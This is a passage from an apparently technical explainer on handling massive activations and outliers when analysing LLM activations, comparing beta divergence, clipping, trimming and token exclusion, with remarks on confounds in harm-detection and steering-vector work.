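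So anyone who wants to use beta divergence on activations should first remove massive activations and then reduce the dimensions. Otherwise, an ordinary principal component analysis would keep the directions of those massive activations.

A prompt read at one token has no variance, so a sum of per-trial divergences would need groups of prompts, perhaps one group for each topic or dataset. A group of 16 prompts could be enough to estimate covariance in only a few dimensions. Beta divergence might then give less weight to a faulty dataset, as it did for unusual people in the EEG study. No study appears to have tested this for harm directions.

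### Simpler remedies

Many artifacts don't require a new divergence. The table applies four treatments to the 128 values from the beginning of this section.

| Treatment | Error in mean | Added variance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 7,800 | |
| Clip values above 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | Also changes real extremes |
| Trim the largest and smallest value | About 0 | About 0 | Can discard rare but valid examples |
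| Leave out the responsible token | 0 | 0 | Requires a known cause |

Leaving out tokens known to carry artifacts is the safest first step. Researchers can exclude the first token from their averages while keeping it in the model's input. Keeping it there matters because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that deleting it made Gemma models worse at predicting text. Deleting it also removed the massive activations from Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models but only reduced them in Gemma 3, so researchers still have to check the result.

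Masking the largest coordinates, as *Risk and Refusal* does, handles extreme values that appear on many tokens. Clipping is useful when the cause is unknown. For variance-ratio methods, researchers could also recompute the leading directions, leaving out a different prompt each time. This would show whether one prompt determines the first direction.

Trimming outliers needs more care in safety work than in EEG, where a strange trial is usually a recording fault. A strange harmful prompt may be a new style of attack that the detector should be trained to catch, so it's better to inspect the prompts a robust method discards than to delete them automatically.

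None of these treatments removes a confound that every example shares, such as an eye movement that follows every cue. Robust methods give less weight to examples that differ from the majority, so a common confound can make their results worse. In the test by Xenos and colleagues described earlier, about 90% of the examples for a concept came from one topic. A trimmed mean might discard the other 10% as outliers, though only those examples help separate the concept from the topic. For comparison, Xenos and colleagues also projected the known topic direction out of the steering vector. This works when researchers know the confound's direction, but otherwise they need matched contrast sets.
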